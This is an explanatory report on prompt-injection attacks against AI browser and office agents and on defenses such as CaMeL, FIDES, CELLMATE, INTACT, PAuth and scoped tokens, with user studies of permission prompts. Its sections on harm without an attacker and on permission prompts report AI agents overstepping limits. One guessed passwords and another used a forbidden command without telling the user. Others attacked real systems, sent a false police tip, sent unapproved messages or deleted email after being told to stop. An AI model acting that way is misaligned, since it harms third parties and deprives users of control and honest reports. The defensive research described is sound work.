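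The surveys are also likely to miss the most capable attackers. Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all searched for stock phrases, but the email in EchoLeak contained none and read like ordinary office correspondence. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and most social media, and no survey of public websites covers private mailboxes. The low counts are good evidence that crude injections are rare and mostly harmless, but they are very weak evidence about targeted attacks on office assistants.

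### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also misuse an account when nobody has tried to manipulate it. While monitoring its tests of Opus 5 and its staff's use of the model, Anthropic found that an unfinished version had tried to get back into a service by guessing common passwords after it was accidentally logged out during a test. It then found another way in that someone had left open. In another case, a nearly finished version used a forbidden command to fetch a web page. In its written reasoning, it mentioned the rule but argued that the rule did not apply, and it did not tell the user what it had done.

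Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored responses, and all of the attempts served some version of the user's goal. But a person who asks an agent to fetch a document has not agreed to let it guess passwords, and the operator of the website receiving the guesses cannot tell that the intention was harmless.

In September 2026, Anthropic described more serious incidents, in which models had acted against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Claude Mythos 5 went on the attack even after the company had reworked one transcript to give stronger signs that the environment was real. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a new classifier now checks for attempts to escape a test environment,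 blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, including a false tip that Claude had sent to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was a failure of integrity and authorization that involved no data theft, but a false tip can still waste investigators' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

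More ordinary mistakes are easier to measure. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an assistant permission to handle certain internal tasks for a colleague, such as updating a tracker. The colleague then sent an email asking for one of those tasks and for a message to someone outside the company, which the user had not approved. The email contained no deception. In 100 such scenarios, GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65, compared with 34 for GPT-5.4 and 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user had stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent none, but GPT-5.2 still sent them in 12%.

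## Which limits still hold when the model has been fooled?

GPT-5.2 could break the rule against outside messages because the rule was only a sentence in its input. A mail server could have enforced the rule by blocking every such message, just as the authority envelope gate rejected every unauthorized request from Hossen's agents.

Limits that ordinary software enforces still work when neither the model nor a classifier recognizes the attack. Each limit removes something the attacker needs. For data theft, that is the assistant's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted content or its ability to send data out, the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

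### Keeping private data out of reach

An agent that browses without the user's cookies sees only what a logged-out visitor would see. If an injected instruction sends it to Gmail, it reaches a login page. Atlas's Agent Mode worked this way until the user turned on its logged-in setting. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that when a user turned the setting on for one task, it stayed on for the next.

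ChatGPT's built-in and cloud browsers give similar protection because they start without the user's existing logins. A separate browser profile does too. If the profile is signed in to one shop, a fooled agent can misuse only that shop account, but each further login exposes another account. Browserbase's *Your AI browser is one malicious &lt;div&gt; away from going rogue* describes a stricter version for companies, in which each session gets a virtual machine that the software destroys afterwards.

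Google's agent can have very different access for the same request, depending on which browser it uses. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini Spark, an assistant that carries out tasks on the web, can work in the user's own Chrome or in a remote browser. In Chrome, it can use every site where the user is signed in, but in the remote browser it stops at a sign-in page until the user takes over. Spark may move to the remote browser if the user closes the laptop during a task. A user who wants only the remote browser's narrower access can turn off browsing in Chrome on that computer.

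Logging out removes the cookies but not the information the assistant can already access. Spark uses past chats, connected apps and the user's location, and Google warns that Gemini may share personal information with the sites it uses for a task. An attacker could use a hostile page to request any of that from a logged-out agent. Logging out also makes the agent less useful, since it can still compare hotels but can't move a dentist's appointment.

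Some products restrict what the agent can do on certain kinds of site. In early 2026, Anthropic's browser extension blocked its agent from sensitive sites such as banks, according to Roesner and Kohlbrenner. Chrome's agent asks the user before it opens a banking or medical site. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that a fixed list of sites triggers the question, so no web page can persuade the agent to skip it. But private data also appears on other sites. A mailbox contains bank letters, test results and password-reset messages, and the one-time code in Brave's attack on Comet came from Gmail. Few people would want an assistant that couldn't open their mailbox.

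Employers can instead permit named sites and block everything else. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists an administrator policy, `GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs`, that specifies the web addresses where the agent may act. An allowlist blocks sites that nobody thought to ban, including the attacker's own, but not a hostile comment on a permitted site. Berschadski (2026) writes in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome's business edition applies a company's data-loss rules to agents, so an agent can't export a customer list if the employee using it isn't allowed to. This limits the damage to what the employee could have done, as file permissions do for Copilot.

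### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

A fixed allowlist suits a company with ten approved tools, but a private user visits different sites for each task. Chrome therefore tries to draw up a new list for each task, a design Google calls Agent Origin Sets.

Parker describes two lists, one of sites that the agent may only read and one of sites where it may also click and type. Suppose a user asks the agent to take the ingredients from a recipe and order them from a grocer. The recipe site goes on the read-only list and the grocer on the other. Chrome withholds frames from any other site, so a hostile advertisement in a frame beside the recipe never reaches the model. The agent can send what it reads only to the grocer. If the model is fooled, the agent might still place a wrong order, but it could not open the user's mail.

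Ordinary code enforces the lists of approved sites, but what goes on them depends on a model's judgment. The planning model proposes sites, and a gating function approves or rejects each one. Before the agent opens a new site, a variant of the User Alignment Critic checks it. The critic is a separate Gemini model that compares proposed actions with the user's goal. Google keeps these checks away from web content, and the critic receives only a short description of the action.

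An attacker can't write to the gate but can write to the planner, which reads web pages and makes the proposals. Suppose a user asks for help planning a trip, and the planner reads on a hotel's page that the discount depends on a booking number in the user's email. The planner then proposes opening Gmail, and a gate that receives only the user's task might well classify email as relevant to travel. Roesner and Kohlbrenner raised this problem but did not test it. They noted that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well that decision withstands malicious input. The gate should stop crude detours, such as a recipe page that sends the agent to a bank, but the attacks on consent screens succeeded with detours that fit the task.

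The first version was also weaker than the full design because it tracked only the sites where the agent could act. In the Washington tests a few weeks later, Gemini in Chrome read frames from other sites, which is consistent with there being no limit on reading. By August 2026, Google's help page and Berschadski both described a limit to sites relevant to the task, but neither mentioned a separate list of sites the agent could read.

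Iqbal points out that even with both lists, text that an advertiser's script writes straight into the recipe page would still reach the model, because Chrome hides frames according to the site they come from.

### Narrowing the way out

To stop leaks through web addresses, Chrome lets the model write only addresses that are already known and public. Parker describes this check as deterministic, meaning it gives the same answer every time without using a model to decide. It should defeat the Trail of Bits trick of putting a stolen name in front of "wikipedia.org", because the resulting address would not already be known.

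The check does not cover what the agent types. A fooled agent can put a secret in a comment, a delivery note or a public profile on a site where it is allowed to act, and the attacker only needs to be able to read one. Brave's attack ended with a reply on Reddit, where it had begun.

Limits enforced by ordinary software still hold when the model has been fooled, because the wording of an injection can't change them. But an attacker can exploit a bug in that software or a careless entry on a list of approved sites, as researchers did with Copilot's code sandbox and its approved image servers.

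### Planning before reading

Limits on which sites an agent can use don't restrict what it does on those sites. An agent that can use a mail site to write to a colleague can also use it to write to a stranger. Researchers have tried to solve this by controlling how untrusted text can influence the agent's actions.

Willison proposed the basic idea, the Dual LLM pattern, in 2023. One model plans and has access to tools, while another reads untrusted text and has none. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, builds on this pattern:

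1. A planning model receives the user's request, but no web pages or emails. It writes a plan that specifies which tools to use and in what order.
2. Ordinary software carries out the plan. It stores any text that comes back from a page or an email, so that later steps can use the text without the planning model reading it.
3. If a step requires someone to understand the text, the software gives it to the other model, which can answer but can't act.
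4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks where the data came from and whether the rules permit this use.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the purpose of fixing the plan before the agent reads anything as keeping untrusted data out of the planner's input. A hostile page can still change the data that moves through the plan, but it can't add a step. The drawback is that a request to "do whatever this email asks" gives the planner almost nothing to work with, because the agent hasn't read the email yet.

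Google says CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's critic. However, Chrome's planning model still reads web pages, which is why Parker calls it "inherently vulnerable" to injection. CaMeL assigns planning to a model that hostile text cannot reach directly, whereas in Chrome such a model, the critic, can only veto what a possibly fooled planner proposes.

### Labeling the data: an email to Ana

Information-flow control tracks data with labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a Microsoft design called FIDES.

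Each piece of data gets an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. When the software combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result.

Before the assistant takes an action with consequences, the software can check that the decision to act is based on trusted data. If the action sends information, the software can also check that every recipient is allowed to read it.

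Suppose the user asks the agent to "summarize this page and email it to Ana". The page is on a company site that only the user, Ana and their colleague Ben may read. Someone has added a sentence to it asking AI assistants to send a copy to a stranger. FIDES would handle the request as follows:

1. The software labels the user's request, including Ana's address, as trusted.
2. The planning model asks for the page. The software labels the text untrusted and readable by the user, Ana and Ben. Because the text is less trusted than the conversation so far, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
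3. The planning model asks an isolated model to summarize the variable. The isolated model reads the sentence about the stranger and may even try to obey it, but it has no tool for sending mail. Its summary goes into another variable with the same labels.
4. The planning model asks to send that variable to Ana. The decision to send and the choice of recipient both came from the user's request, and Ana may read the page. The software sends the email.

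The stranger gets nothing because the planning model never read the sentence. If the model had opened the variable and read the page, the software would have treated the whole conversation as untrusted and refused to send any more email, even to Ana. The rule about readers alone would also have blocked the email to the stranger. If the page were public, that rule would allow the email because anyone may read the text, but the copy would reveal nothing secret.

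The labels track data, but not everything that someone could infer from the agent's behavior. If the agent sends an email only when a confidential figure is above a certain level, a person who sees the email can infer that the figure is above that level. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean blocking nearly every outgoing action once the agent has read anything confidential.

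The team tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. The injections pursued 36 attacker goals. Without the rules, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the rules on, the team counted no successful injections against either.

The count of zero successful attacks against FIDES leaves out three that the benchmark recorded as successes, which Costa and colleagues removed after checking them by hand. Across the agents they tested, they excluded cases where the software had blocked the action, where the rules permitted it, or where the attack had only changed some text. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the rules, but an attack can distort a summary without breaking any.

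The rules also stopped legitimate work. This table shows the share of tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules on | FIDES, rules on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

An ordinary agent with the rules on is just as safe as FIDES in this test, but it often stops working as soon as it reads untrusted text. FIDES hides that text in variables, which lets it complete some of the tasks the ordinary agent can't. The variables helped little with travel tasks, because the rules permit many travel tools even after the agent has read untrusted text, and GPT-4o used the variables poorly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up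 from 41% with GPT-4o.

Both models are old by December 2026 standards, so some of this drawback has probably disappeared, but the rest does not depend on the model. In 43.8% of the banking tasks, the right steps depended on data the agent had to read first, such as a file of instructions. FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks with GPT-4o, already close to the 56.2% whose steps did not depend on such data.

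### Checking the requests behind the clicks

FIDES suits agents whose tools have clear meanings, such as "send email". A browser agent clicks and types, and a click at the same point on the screen may open a message or delete it. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows why rules about clicks and navigation are easy to get around. An agent barred from opening the site Hacker News directly could still search for it on DuckDuckGo and click the result.

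Their design checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. On GitLab, a site for storing code, one particular request adds a new access key to the user's account, whichever button the agent pressed to cause it. CELLMATE uses this in four steps:

1. The website publishes an "agent sitemap", which translates its requests into actions such as viewing a cart or placing an order.
2. The website, or another trusted party such as an employer, writes policies for those actions. One policy might permit orders up to a maximum price.
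3. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and selects the smallest set of policies that the task needs. It sees no web pages at this stage, and the user confirms the selection.
4. A browser extension compares each request from the agent's browser with the selected policies. It blocks actions that they do not permit, as well as requests to unrelated sites.

Even a simple spending limit takes care to enforce. An agent with permission to spend up to $50 could place two orders of $49, so CELLMATE can also count orders. On Amazon, the total may appear on the page but not in the request, so the extension has to read it from the page and make sure it is up to date.

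To test the blocking, Meng and colleagues replaced the agent with 12 scripts that tried to carry out an attacker's goals on GitLab, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker as a collaborator. The user's task was only to comment on a bug report or upvote it. CELLMATE blocked all 12, which is good evidence that the blocking works even when an attacker fully controls the agent. But every goal required an action that the policies forbade, so the test did not cover what an attacker might do with permitted actions.

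Choosing the policies is less reliable because it again depends on a model. Three models picked the right set in 94% to 100% of tasks on shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. Their mistakes included confusing a wishlist with a shopping cart and granting more permissions than a task needed. The models got both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of the 32 shopping tasks that also required a value, such as a price limit.

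The extension made GitLab pages take 7% to 15% longer to load. Meng and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent could finish under the policies.

Getting websites to adopt sitemaps may be the bigger obstacle. The team wrote the 51 entries in its GitLab sitemap by hand and expects websites to write their own to protect their users. Iqbal objects that websites don't publish such maps and can't describe in advance what other companies' scripts will add to a page. If the map is missing or wrong, the user is no safer than before.

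### Showing the model one element at a time

Iqbal's own design, INTACT, needs no cooperation from websites. It relies on what the browser can already find out about each element of a page, such as a link, a text box or a paragraph:

1. As the page loads, INTACT records which company's script created or changed each element.
2. The planning model looks at one element at a time and decides whether the task needs it. The model also sees the user's request and a log of the actions chosen so far, but no text from other elements.
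3. Ordinary software carries out an action only if the element supports it. Nobody can click a plain paragraph, so a paragraph can't cause a click, whatever its text.
4. The software asks the user before it acts on an element from a third party.

Iqbal demonstrates the idea with a checkout page. A payment company adds a hidden box to its card form, with instructions to enter the names of the items in the cart. A planner that reads the whole page enters them, but INTACT's planner does not, because it decides what to do with the box without having read the cart's contents.

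For the main test, Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 copies of real web pages and told the model to follow any injected instructions. The test therefore measured what a fooled agent could do, not how easy it was to fool. An ordinary planner, which read the whole page, followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got past the planner, and none could go further than a request for the user's consent. In 546 of the attacks, the injected instruction was to type someone else's data into the attacker's box. The ordinary planner copied the data in 345 of these cases, and INTACT copied it in none.

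Most of the attacks of this type that reached the user were proposals to click the attacker's "Continue" button, which many people would probably approve. Users would not be asked very often, since 979 of the 1,091 harmless tasks involved no third-party element, and about half of the remaining 112 only needed an answer to a cookie notice or similar dialog.

INTACT appears to complete nearly as many tasks as the ordinary planner, but the evidence is weak. Nobody carried out the plans. A language model compared them and judged that only the ordinary plan was suitable for 40 tasks (3.7%). It could not judge about a third of the plans, and it rated 10.0% of INTACT's plans unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the ordinary ones. INTACT also can't choose the cheaper of two products, because its planner never receives both prices together.

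It is also slow. Planning took a median of 83 seconds per task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the ordinary planner. Iqbal estimates that running some steps in parallel would cut this to about 12.5 seconds.

INTACT assumes that the website is honest and treats whatever the site's own servers deliver as the site's content, so a hostile comment on Reddit would count as Reddit's content. The comment's text still could not direct the agent to another element, but the agent might follow a link in the comment without asking the user.

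### What passes every check

If the page in the example had instead contained an instruction for AI assistants to leave out the deadline, the isolated model might have followed it, and FIDES would have sent Ana a misleading summary from a colleague she trusts. The email would have passed every check, because it went to the right person and she was entitled to read the text. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a stricter rule under which the body of the email must also be trusted. That rule would stop the misleading summary, but it would also stop the agent from sending a summary of any page that an outsider could have written.

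CELLMATE has the same weakness, because a policy that permits comments on a bug report does not check their content. These designs therefore protect confidentiality and authorization much better than they protect integrity.

The checks can also fail when the labels or policies behind them are wrong. If a salary spreadsheet is shared too widely by mistake, a label based on the sharing settings would list every employee as a permitted reader, and the software would let a fooled agent email the file to any of them. For web pages, Nikolić and colleagues proposed Untrusted Content Masking in July 2026, in which the site's owner or a language model marks the parts of a page that strangers can write. Iqbal reports that one wrongly marked element raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% rate for a defense that relied on instructions to the model.

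The hardest cases are tasks whose steps depend on what a page or an email says. FIDES offers a compromise for some of them. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The isolated model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. The planning model sees the answer, and if it is yes, the isolated model fills in the date and the guests. A hostile email can still cause a false yes and put a fake meeting in the calendar, but a single yes or no cannot carry an instruction to do something else. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested, so their results do not show how many more tasks it would let the agent complete.

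In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) goes further and opposes building general-purpose browser agents at all. Vardanyan prefers specialized tools with limits written in code, arguing that even a 1% failure rate is too high for an agent that can reach someone's bank, email and employer. Vardanyan founded a company that makes a browser agent, so this is partly a case for a product. But the task figures from FIDES support part of the argument. In the simulated office, the steps of 95% of the tasks did not depend on untrusted text, and software could in principle protect those tasks while still letting the agent complete them. Copying invoices into an accounting system is one such task. Working through an inbox does depend on untrusted text, because the agent has to read strangers' requests before it can choose its steps.

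## How much of the user's authority should an agent hold, and when should it ask?

Suppose a café owner asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice for $480. The agent has to find the invoice in the owner's email and make one payment from the café's bank account. A stranger has also emailed the owner an injected instruction to pay a different account. If the agent follows that instruction, the result depends on how much of the owner's authority it holds at the bank and whether anyone has to approve the payment.

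### Four ways to let an agent pay

The agent could use the bank's website in a browser where the owner is already logged in. It could instead hold an access token that permits payments in general, or one that permits only this payment. Or the café could open a separate account for the agent, as it might give a bookkeeper their own login.

| Access | What the bank sees | What a fooled agent can do | How the owner ends it | What the log shows |
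|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's logged-in session | Requests from the owner's browser | Almost anything the owner can do on the site | Log out of the session | A payment by the owner |
| Broad token | Requests from an app the owner approved | Pay anyone any amount, up to the bank's limits | Revoke the token | Often just a payment by the owner |
| Token for one task | An approved app and the payment it may make | Pay the plumber $480 | Revoke the token or let it expire | A payment tied to one task |
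| Agent account | Requests from the agent under its own name | Whatever the café lets that account do | Disable the account | A payment by the agent |

The logged-in session gives the owner the least protection, but it is the only option that needs nothing from the bank. That is why browser agents already work on so many sites. These agents bypass the controls services have built for programs, as South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards.

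A separate account determines whose name appears on a payment, but it doesn't limit the payment's size. If the café gives the agent's account the same rights as the owner's, a fooled agent can do as much damage as it could from the owner's account. The café could combine two of the options by giving the agent its own account and issuing that account a token for each task.

### Why permission to "make payments" is too broad

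Most connectors get their access tokens through OAuth. Once the owner approves the scopes on the bank's consent screen, the bank gives the agent's software a short-lived code, which the software exchanges for a token. The bank then checks on every request that the token's scopes cover that type of request.

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish an operator, such as "transfer money", from an operation, such as "transfer $480 to the plumber". OAuth scopes cover operators. To have one invoice paid, the owner must let the agent make transfers in general, and the bank never learns which amount or recipient the owner intended. When the team simulated requests with altered amounts and recipients, scope checks allowed them all.

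A "read mail" scope is too broad for the same reason. The mail service can't easily offer a narrower one, because nobody knows which message contains the invoice until the agent has searched for it.

A scope such as "transfer up to $500" would reduce the loss, but a fooled agent could still send $499 to a thief. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets a permission request include exact details. That would be enough for the plumber's payment if the owner already knew the amount and account number. Sharma and colleagues object that each step of a longer task would then need its own approval, and that no scope can contain a figure that doesn't exist yet, such as a quarter of tomorrow's balance at another bank. Their objection is much stronger for tasks that involve several services than for a single payment.

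### Turning a request into a permission

Sharma and colleagues' alternative, PAuth, treats the user's request itself as the permission. Their example is "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account":

1. The user reviews the request, and the interface sends a signed copy to both banks.
2. A language model at each bank translates the request into code. From this, Chase works out which transfer to expect: one to Citi, for the Citi balance divided by four.
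3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 and signs a record of where the figure came from, so the agent can't change it.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $100 to Citi, and Chase accepts. If the agent asked for $101 or named another recipient, Chase would ask the user first.

Each bank works out for itself what the request permits, so it does not have to trust the agent. Like PAuth, Hossen's authority envelope gate compares requests with the user's task, but PAuth can handle amounts that the agent has to look up during the task.

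In tests on simulated banking, shopping, travel and office services, PAuth allowed all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 hostile requests, which changed an amount or recipient, used the wrong tool, or skipped a condition the user had set. Of the legitimate tasks, 44 needed at least three requests to a service, so approving each request by hand would have been tedious.

For these results, Sharma and colleagues assume that the request is unambiguous and that the user has read it carefully. They treat vague language as a separate problem. They also expect that a mistranslated request from a bank's model will usually lead to an unnecessary question to the user rather than a theft, because the bank refuses anything it did not expect.

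PAuth would protect the café owner less well if the request were "pay the plumber's latest invoice", because the amount and account number would come from an email. The mail service could certify what the email contained but not that the bill was genuine, so a convincing fake invoice could pass every check.

PAuth also requires every service to run a language model and receive the user's request, and a bank has little reason to adopt it before others do. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests simpler tokens. Researchers list the permitted actions for each task by hand. One version also ties the token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it. An agent fooled by prompt injection still has the key, so only the list of permitted actions limits what it can do.

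Security engineers have wanted to limit permissions to a single task since the 1970s, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). Companies settled for giving people permissions by job role because nobody could issue an employee a new set for each task. An agent receives its tasks as text, so software can work out the permissions each time. A fooled agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is, but this protection depends on the software interpreting the task correctly.

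### Acting for someone without posing as them

An agent that uses the user's session impersonates the user. South recommends delegation instead, in which the agent proves who it is and whom it acts for. An access token can identify the user in its `sub` field and the agent in its `act` field. A bank, for example, can then apply stricter rules to the agent than to the user and record both in its log.

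*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposed building such tokens on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "Sign in with" buttons. Users could set rules for all their agents in one place. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) is a draft extension with standard fields for an agent's identity and the chain of delegation behind a request.

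The industry has adopted the more conventional parts first. The Model Context Protocol, which connects assistants to tools, uses OAuth 2.1. Microsoft and Okta sell systems that let companies approve, audit and retire agents much as they manage employees' accounts. South considers existing standards adequate for an assistant that uses several tools within one company, but finds large gaps when an agent works across organizations. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards, reaches a similar conclusion and calls several of the newer proposals incomplete.

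One of those gaps is in withdrawing access. Suppose the café's agent passes the payment to a second agent that specializes in accounts. If the owner then revokes the first agent's access, the second may still hold a working token. South suggests limiting how many times a token can be used, which limits the harm if access is revoked too late. For example, a token good for one payment couldn't be used again after the plumber had been paid.

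A log that names both the agent and the owner still does not record why the agent acted. The entry "Agent, for owner, paid $480 to account 2291" would look the same whether the account number came from the owner or from a stranger's email. To investigate a theft, the café would also need the original request, the source of the account number and a record of any approval.

Browser agents are the hardest to log because their clicks look to a website like the user's own. Web Bot Auth, a proposal backed by Cloudflare, Vercel and Browserbase, would have these agents attach a cryptographic signature to each web request. The signature identifies the company running the agent but does not prove that the user ordered a payment. Amazon and Perplexity are disputing, among other things, whether an agent must identify itself to a website at all.

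### What current assistants ask about

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five products in May and June 2026 to see when they asked the user before acting. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode was the strictest. It asked about every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance.

ChatGPT's agent mode, by contrast, had no permission settings for the remote browser it works in. It freely took actions there, such as opening Gmail, that needed permission in chat mode. The same company's product could therefore ask the café owner about everything or nothing, depending on the mode.

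The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, the chatbot once created an email draft without asking. The browser's technical log showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. Claude's explanation, that it had inferred permission from the user's request, is weak evidence of the cause because models often can't report accurately on the software around them. The only way the researchers found to turn this behavior off was to remove Claude's access to the tool.

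Codex had a similar automatic review, but it was a visible setting, off by default. Claude Cowork asked before using a folder, but the researchers could not find a way to withdraw that permission within the app. A new session started without the permission, but a reopened session still had it.

These findings are a snapshot of products that change every few weeks. They are consistent with *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), a wider survey of 21 agent products. In April 2026, 15 of the 21 asked users to approve actions as they arose. None labeled data as trusted or untrusted in a way users could control, although researchers had published eight papers on the idea.

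### What people do with the prompts

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how well people stop an agent that does more than they asked. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were part of the job and 7 went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

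One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model approved routine actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Average time spent | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
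| The user, every time | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| A model first, then the user | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

The model passed all seven unrequested actions to users, who approved 46% of them. Writing rules did not help, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and so put off the decision. In the group that wrote rules, participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Participants in all three groups felt they had a lot of control.

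Some of those approvals were probably sensible. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travelers would welcome. The money and messages were imaginary, so mistakes did no real harm. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group late in the study, which makes the comparison between groups less reliable. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the rule-writing group was still clearly worse than the group that approved everything, but not clearly worse than the group with a model reviewer. Still, more than a third of the people who saw every action let the agent read private messages that it didn't need for the job.

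In real use, prompts also arrive far more often than 18 times a day. Wang and colleagues estimate that one programming task can trigger dozens. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people who use agents, only three reported reading permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. That choice grants a permanent permission, so at the café, clicking "Always Allow" on the plumber's invoice could also approve the next payment, whoever receives it.

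The same study tested prompts that let people approve an action within limits, such as sending email only to addresses at one company. Participants chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they did with ordinary prompts. The sample was only 16 people, but the approach addresses the cause of the problem, because a good limit spares the user later prompts without giving the agent access to the whole account.

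An assistant can also ask less often by predicting the user's answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in various situations. Their system combined a language model that learned from each person's earlier choices with a method that used the choices of people who had decided similarly. It predicted decisions correctly 85.1% of the time, or 66.9% when it had no history for that person. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system made only high-confidence predictions, but this left many decisions to the user.

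An error rate of 15% might be acceptable for sharing a seat preference with an airline but not for paying invoices, which Wu and colleagues did not set out to automate. They also found that participants often shared more than they needed to, so a system that learns from such people will overshare on their behalf.

### Who should write the prompt

A payment prompt, like the preview of an outgoing email, has to come from trusted software. A fooled model could display "Pay the plumber's invoice?" while preparing to pay a thief, and any text from a web page may have been written by an attacker.

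Ordinary software should therefore fill in the confirmation prompt with the amount, account number and account holder's name from the payment request. It should hold the request until the owner approves it, then send exactly what it displayed. Telling the model to ask first is not enough. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

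Even trustworthy software may be unable to determine what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents that work on users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. A prompt might show the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval.

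Yan tested whether a language model could sort tools into plain categories, such as "spends money" or "deletes something", based on their technical descriptions. The model identified the main action correctly for 90% of tools it had not seen before. But when Yan simulated "never" rules, 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked got through. These descriptions were honest, whereas a malicious developer could describe a payment tool as a calculator, so Yan concludes that this sorting cannot serve as a security boundary by itself.

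The bank doesn't have this difficulty. It knows exactly what a transfer request will do, which makes it the best author of the prompt.

### Asking the owner to prove it again

A bank can also require fresh authentication, meaning a fingerprint, password or code at the moment of payment, even though the owner is already logged in. An agent that holds only the owner's session cannot supply this.

The check has to use something the agent can't reach. A code sent by email is a poor choice if the agent can read the owner's email, as the theft of the one-time code through Comet showed. A fingerprint on a separate phone is much safer if the phone also shows the amount and the recipient. Otherwise the owner may approve a payment to a thief, believing it is going to the plumber.

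Services should apply the same check when someone connects a new app, adds a payee or changes the recovery address. These changes may not move any money, but they can let an attacker return later.

A standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) can send such requests to the owner's phone while the agent continues with other work. South recommends it partly because the agent can attach a message explaining what it wants to do. A manipulated model could write a misleading message, so the bank should show its own description of the payment alongside the agent's message or instead of it.

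*AI Identity* objects that CIBA can't keep up with agents that work at machine speed. That is a good reason not to use CIBA for every action, but an agent that pays a few invoices a week needs few approvals. South suggests letting routine requests through and contacting the owner only about unusual ones, but software would again have to decide which requests are unusual.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the owner's approval in a form others can check later. The owner signs an "Intent Mandate", which states what the agent may buy, and then a "Cart Mandate" for the specific purchase. If the owner has authorized purchases in advance, the agent may produce the Cart Mandate itself, provided the purchase meets the stated conditions exactly. The signatures would help settle a dispute over who approved what, but not if the owner had signed a vague Intent Mandate.

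### What official bodies advise

NIST (2026), the US standards institute, published final guidelines in September on protecting access tokens from misuse. According to Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, the guidelines cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, check and revoke tokens. The stated aim is to avoid exposing tokens to attackers. That would protect the café from someone who steals the agent's token, but not from someone who tricks the agent into misusing it, because the agent can do that without exposing the token.

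NIST has also begun a series of blog posts specifically about agents. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, argues for giving agents a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) then discusses how to design the systems that manage those identities, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue agents, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). A company can respond to a rogue agent much faster if each agent has its own account, because staff can disable that account without locking out the agent's user.

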